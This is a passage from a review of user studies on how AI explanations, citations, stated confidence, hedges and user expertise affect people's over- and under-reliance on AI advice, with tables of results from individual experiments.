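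*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation's value for a single decision depends on whether it lets the user check the answer. Suppose an AI says that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the user must either solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI draws the route, the user can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall, without needing to know how the AI found it.

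The check has limits. If the AI's route crosses a wall, the maze may still have another way through. A route to one exit would also hardly help someone decide which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld expect that the AI would have to draw the shortest route to each.

The same kind of explanation can let users check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If an AI says Einstein was born in Ulm, users can confirm it from a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia. But when an AI rates a film review as favourable and highlights praise for the special effects, users can't tell whether the rating is right, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. They have to read the rest of the review, which means doing the task themselves.

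Explanations that only describe the AI's reasoning can lead users to accept a wrong answer because the reason is believable, or to reject a right answer because the reason is bad. Such explanations help when they expose an obvious flaw, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung, but Fok and Weld think this is rare. No explanation can confirm a prediction about whether someone will reoffend, because the outcome depends partly on things that neither the user nor the AI can see.

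### Where explanations have helped

Fok and Weld compared their argument with 29 results from earlier studies, asking each time whether people with an AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone. They judged that in 24 cases the explanations gave people no real way to check the AI's answer. In 21 of those, people with the AI did not do better than both. In the other three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

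In the remaining five cases, users could check the answer, and users working with the AI did better than either did alone. The tasks were a trivia quiz, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions that users could discuss with the AI. In each task, once users saw the grounds for a right answer, they could recognise it with less work than finding it themselves.

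This perfect split is weaker evidence than it looks. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed a check after the results were known, and some of those decisions were close. They counted written reasons for answers about long documents as uncheckable in one study, but as checkable in another where users could question the AI. The trivia quiz is also a doubtful success. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which Weld co-wrote, lists the same quiz study among those in which people working with the AI did not beat the AI alone. All 29 results come from AI systems that are now outdated, so later experiments with language models are a better test.

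### Reasons that persuade

Many early experiments used an AI that was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people follow its advice more often also raised their scores. Bansal and colleagues instead chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, or answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test. Each condition had about 100 people, who learned after each question whether they had been right.

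Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. Together they reached 89% without explanations and 88% when the AI highlighted the words behind its answer. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy in any of the three tasks.

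These averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, the AI's explanations made people more willing to accept its advice whether it was right or wrong, so they tended to do better when it was right and worse when it was wrong.

On book reviews, by contrast, when the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people working alone usually got right, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed them and became more careful. This interpretation fits the verifiability argument, since people could see for themselves that the answer was wrong, but it was made after the fact.

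Some participants saw explanations made up of phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand as the most convincing. On the beer reviews, 53% of people found these explanations useful, compared with 38% for the AI's own, but the people who saw them were not significantly more accurate. In another version, the AI also highlighted evidence for the opposite answer whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed less often with its low-confidence advice, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

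The AI in this experiment used a language model from 2019, so the results are dated. *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation* (Yao, 2026), a master's thesis, reports a newer test of highlighted words, with no more encouraging results. People judged whether news items were true before and after seeing an AI's verdict. When the verdict was wrong, their final answers matched it about 61% of the time, with or without highlighted words. There were few wrong verdicts in each condition, so the highlights could still have modestly raised or lowered over-reliance. Written explanations did slightly better in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues.

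### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Language models usually explain their answers with supporting details, even when not asked to. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of these details from that of links to sources. The study gave 308 people in the United States eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, and an AI called "Theta" answered each question.

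Theta's answer could be right or wrong, and it came with or without an explanation and with or without three links. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, so Theta was right half the time. Participants did not know this and never learned which answers were right. The researchers generated the explanations in advance by asking GPT-4o, now outdated, why a given answer was correct, even when it wasn't.

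| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages people's accuracy when Theta was right and their accuracy when it was wrong. In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

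Explanations raised people's agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources helped people tell the two apart, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. People's ratings of how well Theta justified its answers suggest why. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the justification 5.52 when an explanation supported a right answer and 5.51 when it supported a wrong one, so GPT-4o evidently justified both equally well. When sources accompanied the explanation, the ratings were 5.99 for right answers and 5.44 for wrong ones.

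Sources alone best protected people from wrong answers, but people followed right answers most often when they had both sources and explanations. If people responded the same way to a more accurate AI, adding explanations to the sources would make them more accurate overall once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that good models are right far more often than Theta was. Adding explanations could therefore be worthwhile, even though people would accept more of the AI's wrong answers.

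Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the 12 for right answers did. One, for the Brazil question, gave the answer as "yes" but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

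In this experiment, only wrong answers had contradictory explanations, and Kim and colleagues expected most people to be able to notice the contradictions. People still followed those answers more than two-thirds of the time. The comparison is rough, because the contradictions always came with the same three questions, which may have differed in other ways. The experiment also can't show whether a contradiction would make people reject a correct answer, since no correct answer came with one.

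Using the sources took effort, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who had opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but ignored them. This gap may exist because more careful people clicked more. Most of those who clicked still answered incorrectly, although the links were real and mostly led to accurate information.

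### Citations that nobody opens

A link can affect trust even if nobody opens it. Theta gave links equally often with right and wrong answers, so a link was no indication of whether an answer was right. But 29 participants said they had rejected answers for lacking sources.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how irrelevant citations affect trust. In March 2024, 303 people each asked ten questions of their own to a chatbot based on GPT-4, which is long outdated, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, and others saw one or five. Among those who saw citations, some got links from a web search based on the answer, and the rest got links picked at random from those for other people's questions.

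Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants could hover over a citation to see where it led, but they did so for only 9.8% of the answers that had citations. For most answers, then, they were reacting to the mere presence of a citation, which is the opposite of what Liao and Sundar call "expensive cues".

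People who checked a citation trusted the answer less. Ding and colleagues connect this with the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them, so people would check when they already doubt the answer. But checking could also cause doubt if the link turns out to be irrelevant, and the experiment can't fully separate these explanations. It measured trust, not reliance, and did not record whether the chatbot's answers were right.

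### Evidence on the same page

People may ignore links because following them is a nuisance. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, January 2026) put the evidence one click away, on the same page as the AI's verdict. In the study, 208 people assessed eight claims that professional fact-checkers had examined, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI gave a verdict and a percentage certainty, and participants could open two documents on which it had based them. They then chose between using the verdict and doing more research. The verdict was right for half the claims.

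One group read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. A third group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage.

| What the AI explained | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Its uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| Nothing | 73% | 36% | 83% |

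The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often participants used the verdicts. In all three groups, they used correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, a much wider gap than in the Theta experiment. Only three of the 208 participants never opened a document. Participants said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions and the AI's explanation in 52%. They were less likely to open every document when they had a real explanation, so explanations seem to have replaced some of the checking.

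These results fit the verifiability argument but don't prove it. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. Participants could also choose to do more research, a cautious option that people in the Theta experiment didn't have. The documents were also sometimes enough on their own. In a pilot where people judged the claims themselves, they focused on the documents and paid little attention to the AI, so Warren and colleagues changed the task so that participants assessed the AI's verdict instead.

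The style of the documents was also a superficial cue. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style. Several found documents with statistics more credible, although they couldn't tell where the numbers came from.

After the last claim, participants answered questions about how much they trusted the AI. Those who trusted it more followed its verdicts more often (a correlation of 0.43) and relied more on its explanations (0.26), but used the evidence less often (−0.29). The paper also reports negative correlations between trust and following the AI within each of the three groups, which are hard to reconcile with the positive overall figure. They average −0.29, so they are probably correlations between trust and evidence use instead.

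Because participants rated their trust at the end, the direction of the effect is unclear. People who trusted the AI may have felt little need to check, or those who checked may have found mistakes and lost trust. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If that is typical, people who trust the AI too much, and so most need to see the evidence, are the least likely to look at it.

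### Matching the explanation to the user's trust

One response is to change what the system shows according to how much the user trusts it at that moment. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried this with college graduates answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems in a two-step experiment. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

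The AI was simulated, so the researchers could control how often it was right. One version was right 71% of the time and stated its confidence accurately. Another, used only for the science questions, was right 64% of the time and overstated its confidence. Without help, people got 67% of the science questions right, and the doctors got 74% of the diagnoses right.

Doctors' trust in the AI strongly affected what they did when they disagreed with it. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, but 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

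Srinivasan and Thomason then showed participants explanations written by GPT-4o, which either supported the AI's answer or gave reasons it might be wrong. Some participants saw supporting explanations only when their last trust rating was below 5, and others saw counter-explanations only when it was above 8. The researchers compared both groups with people who never saw an explanation and people who always did. Each condition had 30 people for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses.

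The main measure, "total inappropriate reliance", adds the share of wrong advice that people followed to the share of right advice they rejected. If people followed right and wrong advice more often by the same amount, the total would not change. Compared with no explanations, supporting explanations reduced the total by 9% to 38% at moments of low trust, and counter-explanations reduced it by 19% to 36% at moments of high trust. Accuracy at those moments improved by up to about 20%. The gains were smaller across disagreements at all levels of trust.

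Showing the same explanations all the time worked less well. Constant supporting explanations lowered the doctors' accuracy, and with the overconfident AI, people who always saw counter-explanations did worse at moments of high trust than people who saw none. A supporting explanation seems to help someone who is about to dismiss good advice, but may only reassure someone who is already too trusting. Kizilcec's peer-grading experiment may show a similar pattern, since the explanation seemed to restore trust only among disappointed learners.

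The size of these effects is uncertain. People who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer, so part of the benefit may have come from the delay. In a separate test with the science questions, a 10-second pause at moments of high trust reduced over-reliance without any explanation. The explanations could also have changed who reported low trust, so the groups compared at low trust may no longer have been alike.

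The approach also worked with a real language model, the small and now outdated Llama 3.1 8B, in a test with 60 people answering science questions. When trust was low or high and people initially disagreed with the AI, those whose AI adapted its explanations were right 67.8% of the time, compared with 58.4% for those whose AI did not.

All of this depended on participants reporting their trust after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust from the record of who had been right and how confident the AI had been. Estimates from the best of their five methods correlated at only 0.51 with participants' own ratings, and none of the methods could reliably identify when trust was low or high. An assistant in ordinary use would therefore have to keep asking users how much they trusted it, and they would often not know whether its last answer had been right.

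## Stated confidence and expressions of doubt

Stated confidence is the cue closest to what users need, because a figure such as 80% is a direct estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, whereas even a good explanation leaves them to work that out. But stated confidence helps only if it tracks the system's accuracy and users interpret it as intended.

Like people's trust, a system's confidence can match its accuracy on average without showing which answers are wrong. To show that, it also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

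### How well models' confidence tracks accuracy

Researchers often measure this kind of discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews earlier studies of language models answering factual questions, in which AUCs mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85.

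Confidence that good is informative, but using it to filter out wrong answers also removes many right ones. In one example from the review, a model that is wrong 25% of the time could cut its error rate to 5% only by withholding more than half of its right answers. The AUCs come from studies published in 2024 and 2025, some of them on models as old as GPT-4, so newer models may do better. However, the review finds that most leading models still rarely decline to answer, and as a result they give more invented facts.

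Researchers sometimes measure a model's confidence from its internal probabilities or by comparing many answers to the same question, but users see only the wording of an answer. That wording can also depend on the model's instructions. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) warns of overconfidence, especially when a model is given the role of an expert.

### What users read into an answer

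*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. Each of 301 people read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The answers came from three models that have since been superseded: GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o, which answered trivia questions.

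In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model's internal confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error: people, default explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error: people, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| AUC: model's internal confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
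| AUC: people, default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC: people, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With the models' default explanations, people generally overestimated how often the answers were right and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The choice of questions may have exaggerated the overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-4o was right on 63% of the trivia questions in the experiment but 85% of a larger sample. People who expected its usual accuracy would have been too optimistic, but that doesn't explain why they were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

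In a second experiment, explanations began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. People gave higher estimates when the phrase was more confident, as intended. Longer explanations also raised their estimates but didn't help them judge. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers that gave only the phrase.

The figures for matched wording come from a simulation. Steyvers and colleagues varied the phrases independently of the model's confidence, then kept only the cases where the two matched. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that worked best on the same data, which overstates how well the method works. Averaged over all possible cut-offs, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 and the calibration error 0.20, both still better than with default explanations.

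Better-matched wording did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one. Wording that signals doubt is more useful to someone who can look the answer up or ask an expert.

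Words also convey confidence only roughly. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52%, and "I'm completely sure it's" 92%. But they relied on "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% of the time, well above "pretty sure", which they relied on no more often than a plain "I would say it's". The published percentages are multiples of four, so perhaps only 25 people judged each phrase.

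### When the stated confidence is wrong

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people which of three American cities a photograph showed. A scripted AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice photographs without feedback, only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one had noticed the mismatch.

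Another 126 people did the same task, but the researchers told them whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them the right answer after each practice photograph. The table shows how often people took the AI's advice in the main task and how many percentage points of accuracy they gained from it.

| AI's average stated confidence | Advice taken, no warning | Accuracy gain, no warning | Advice taken, with warning | Accuracy gain, with warning |
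|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 | 45% | 7.0 |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 | 59% | 12.5 |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 | 46% | 8.0 |

Without a warning, overstated confidence led people to follow more wrong advice, and understated confidence led them to reject more correct advice. With the warning, about three-quarters of people recognised that the AI's stated confidence didn't match its accuracy. Those with the overconfident AI followed less wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice, so they gained little.

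People who were warned that the AI was overconfident trusted its answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before. It would have been more sensible to subtract ten points from each confidence figure the AI gave. The warning may have encouraged the loss of trust, because its example described an AI that claimed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. But the example for the underconfident AI made that AI sound better than it was, and people still trusted its answers less. They seem to have treated misstated confidence in either direction as a sign that the AI was generally unreliable. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a colleague, taking overconfidence for arrogance and low confidence for lack of skill.

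In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people answer 20 logic puzzles before and after seeing advice from a simulated AI. The AI was right on half the puzzles and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. On eight puzzles the label suited the answer, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven the label was misleading, with high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. Seeing the advice raised people's accuracy by 20 points on the eight puzzles with suitable labels and by 2 points on the seven with misleading ones. When people had first answered wrongly and the AI was right, they usually accepted its advice if its confidence was labelled high and rejected it if its confidence was labelled low.

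Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed when the labels were wrong, since they rated the well-labelled advice as slightly more useful. But people who simply followed the labels would have produced much the same difference in accuracy. Participants had little chance to learn when to ignore the labels, because the same AI gave both well-labelled and badly labelled advice. The two sets also contained different puzzles in a fixed order, which may explain some of the difference.

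### Hedges that say nothing about accuracy

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but..." expresses doubt without a number. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of hedge with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional search engine, based on responses that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had given in July 2023. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw a first-person hedge on half of the answers, and another saw an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but...", on half. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

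| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI that never hedged | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group: answers without a hedge | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group: answers with a hedge | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group: answers without a hedge | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal group: answers with a hedge | 83% | 48% |

Both kinds of hedge reduced over-reliance, but on questions the AI got wrong, people who saw hedges were still right far less often than people who had no AI. Since the hedges carried no information, they probably helped by making people check. People in the first-person group said they searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. That group was also more accurate overall than people whose AI never hedged (73% against 64%). Its accuracy was about the same with and without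 a hedge, so the occasional hedge may have made people more careful throughout.

Expressing doubt at random is less useful when the AI is usually right. At the rates in the table, impersonal hedges would lead users to lose more right answers than they gained once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, the figure is about 74%. These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis, but they show why a system that hedges every answer could make its users less accurate.

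Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better, because only these differed significantly from no hedging in overall agreement and accuracy. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of hedge is weaker. In a direct comparison, the only significant difference was that people were less willing to use the system that hedged in the first person.

### Less over-reliance without better judgement

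Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three other ways to make people more cautious. In a two-step experiment, 400 participants answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. The advice came from GPT-4o, a now outdated model, and was equally likely to be right or wrong on the logic questions.

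One group saw a disclaimer telling them to verify the information. Another saw red or pink highlighting on the words to which the model had assigned low probability. A third got advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so they had to work it out. The table covers the logic questions on which people's first answer differed from the advice.

| Advice | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Ratio of following right to following wrong advice |
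|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| With the answer left unstated | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that people followed right and wrong advice equally often. Highlighting and leaving the answer unstated both significantly reduced over-reliance, but neither significantly raised the ratio. People also rejected right advice more often, which partly offset the gain.

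The trade-off was clearer in the jar task. If any movement towards the advice counts as reliance, people ignored bad advice 43% of the time when the final number was left out, compared with 15% when the advice was unchanged. But they also used good advice less often, 67% of the time instead of 91%. Some may have decided that the calculation wasn't worth doing.

Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, and only on the logic questions. This is surprising because the same disclaimer appeared with every answer, so it could not help people tell which ones were wrong. People who saw it also spent little extra time on the advice. The result was barely significant (p = 0.04) and was not corrected for the number of tests, so it needs to be replicated. Bo and colleagues also warn that users may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see all the time.

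On the logic questions, people's confidence in their own answers rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they had made the right choice. A user may therefore feel more confident after consulting an AI without good reason.

### The user's confidence and the AI's

When a user and an AI disagree, going with whichever is more confident works only if both are well calibrated. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports three user studies on the calibration of people's self-confidence, including a comparison of ways to improve it.

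An AI's stated confidence can also change how confident people are in their own judgments. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person made 40 predictions alone, 40 alongside an AI and 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged 80%. In the middle stage, people stated their confidence in each prediction before seeing the AI's output for that case. Even so, their average confidence moved closer to the AI's, and it stayed closer in the last stage, without the AI.

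People working alone were right only 64% of the time, and they did not improve. If someone's confidence rises from 70% to 80% while their accuracy stays at 64%, they become more overconfident and may reject advice they need. Moving towards 80% would make someone who starts at 90% less overconfident.

Feedback on each prediction weakened the effect. Among people who received it, confidence in the last stage was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. Every group worked with the AI in the middle stage, so practice may explain some of the change, although the shift appeared when people began working with the AI.

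### When doubt makes a system more credible

Most participants in the medical experiment thought the search engine hedged because it couldn't answer the question. But a few thought it was trying to protect its credibility or, as one put it, "to appear more human, encourage confidence, and appear thoughtful". Kim and colleagues note that such interpretations may not reduce over-reliance. On average, though, neither kind of hedge significantly changed how trustworthy people thought the system was.

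A specific hedge gives the user something to check, unlike a vague one, which a system can add without effort. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) scores medical answers on a five-point scale that reflects this difference. A stock phrase telling the user to consult a doctor scores 2, while pointing out that nobody can rule out a condition without a chest X-ray scores 3. A top score requires separating what is established from what is only probable or possible and, where relevant, suggesting a next step. The rubric grades only the answers, so it can't show whether patients would make better decisions with them.

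*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) provides the clearest sign that showing uncertainty can increase reliance. In the study, 135 people identified blurred images with help from one of three image classifiers, all now outdated. Some saw only the classifier's first choice, while others saw all 16 options, shaded by its confidence in each, so they could also see when it was uncertain.

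With the best classifier, the shading lowered the odds that people would change their first answer by 30% and raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14%. With the worst, it raised the odds of a change by 56% and lowered the odds of a correct final answer by 23%. If changing an answer meant following the classifier, the same display made people rely less on good advice and more on bad advice. This is uncertain because people who saw the shading could also have switched to the classifier's second or third choice. The worst classifier also had the least accurate confidence scores, and Tejeda Lemus and colleagues can't tell whether these or its poor answers made people less likely to answer correctly.

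## How the user's expertise changes the effect of a cue

The experiments described so far mostly used lay people or crowd workers. A doctor who sees an AI's explanation or confidence figure can judge it against years of training. This should help the doctor catch wrong advice, but it can also lead them to dismiss advice that is correct.

### Skill, self-knowledge and familiarity with AI

"Expertise" can mean skill at the task, accurate knowledge of one's own skill, or familiarity with AI. Studies often treat these as one thing, although they can have opposite effects.

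Skill gives users evidence about a case beyond the AI's advice. Suppose an AI answers two-choice questions correctly 80% of the time. Working alone, one user would be right 90% of the time and another 60%, and both users' errors are independent of the AI's.

| | User who is right 90% of the time | User who is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the AI is right if it agrees | 97% | 86% |
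| Chance that the AI is right if it disagrees | 31% | 73% |

When the AI disagrees, the skilled user should keep their answer and the less skilled one should switch.

To do this, users must know how accurate they are. If the less skilled user believes they are right 90% of the time, they will keep their answer in every disagreement and score 60%, instead of the 80% they would get by following the AI. A skilled user who underestimates their own accuracy will follow the AI in every disagreement and score 80% instead of 90%.

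As people become familiar with AI, they could learn which errors to expect and which cues, such as fluent writing, to ignore. But they could also come to rely on AI out of habit, or distrust it so much that they reject its advice whether it is right or wrong.

### Doctors reading scans

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who have less training in reading X-rays. The participants diagnosed eight chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was right for six and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but some of the doctors were told it came from an AI.

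Radiologists were better at recognising bad advice. They rated wrong advice about a point lower than right advice, while the other doctors rated it about half a point lower. Radiologists also gave lower ratings to advice with the AI label. But the label made no significant difference to either group's diagnoses, and both groups were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, by 40 percentage points for radiologists and 38 for the others. The ratings were therefore a poor guide to how much the doctors relied on the advice.

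Among radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both cases with wrong advice, compared with 42% of the other doctors. Gaube and colleagues call doctors who missed both "susceptible", but two cases are a very small test. Judging from the published figures, radiologists got about half of these cases right. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of getting each case right, a quarter would miss both by luck. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show how many of the errors the advice caused.

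In a follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube and colleagues (2023) gave doctors only correct advice, with or without a mark on the X-ray showing where the problem was. The marks raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the less specialised doctors and by 3.4 points among radiologists, but only the first increase was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the marks helped the less specialised doctors more, because the difference between the groups is small and the main statistical model did not test it. The study also did not test marks on wrong advice, which might have misled doctors just as effectively.

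The AI label also had a different effect in this experiment. Radiologists rated advice about equally under either label, and they were more confident in their diagnoses when they thought the advice came from an AI. Better advice may explain the difference, or attitudes to AI may have changed between the two experiments.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. Each rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, on a standard scale, after seeing a suggestion from what they believed was an AI. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

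| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was right, which is consistent with skill helping people detect errors. Even so, if these rates apply to the 40 later mammograms, the most experienced radiologists got about 71% right and the least experienced about 62%, compared with 70% for anyone who followed every suggestion.

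According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not tested radiologists without AI. Some of the errors might have happened anyway. The ten correct suggestions at the start also gave the radiologists a good reason to trust the system.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compared nine readers' assessments of brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 63% of readings without the AI but only 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each group had only 30 readings per condition, so a modest effect on the most experienced readers is still possible.

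The kind of error may explain why the most experienced readers resisted the AI here but often followed it in the mammogram study. A false mark shows readers where to look, and a skilled reader can inspect that spot and reject it. A missed finding leaves no mark to inspect, and skill helps little if the reader barely examines that part of the image. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later study in which the AI failed to flag some cancers. The share of cancers that readers typically found fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

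### Professionals who discount advice

Professionals can also lose accuracy by ignoring advice. In *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 70 US national security professionals and 301 lay people estimated a person's weight from a photograph and forecast three events, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. They answered before and after receiving advice, which was the same whether it was labelled as coming from an algorithm or from other people.

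Lay people moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. Their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people when the advice was labelled algorithmic, and Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring it made the professionals' forecasts less accurate.

That conclusion rests on only three forecasts, and the advice on one of them turned out badly. It gave a 12% chance that Western governments would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016, which happened on 29 December. On the version of the Brier score that Logg and colleagues used, which runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), the advice averaged 0.68 across the three forecasts, worse than the 0.50 someone would have scored by saying 50% every time. The professionals may also have started with worse forecasts. They discounted human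 advice too, but were no less accurate than lay people who received it.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, tested more cases and varied the explanations. They had 47 trained tutors and 48 crowd workers judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. GPT-4, now outdated, gave verdicts that were right 80% of the time.

| What participants saw | Tutors wrong when the AI was wrong | Crowd workers wrong when the AI was wrong | Tutors wrong when the AI was right | Crowd workers wrong when the AI was right |
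|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% | 54% | 25% | 22% |
| Verdict only | 66% | 76% | 21% | 13% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 65% | 79% | 20% | 10% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 75% | 80% | 16% | 12% |

The tutors over-relied on the AI less than the crowd workers did, but under-relied on it more. Their training had given them no advantage at the task. Without AI, they were right 70% of the time and the crowd workers 71%, perhaps because everyone first completed a short lesson on effective praise. The tutors apparently trusted their own judgement more, though it was no better, and the AI's verdict alone raised their accuracy by less than a percentage point, compared with almost three for the crowd workers. If both groups responded to a weaker AI as they did to this one, the tutors would do better than the crowd workers once the AI was right less than about 57% of the time.

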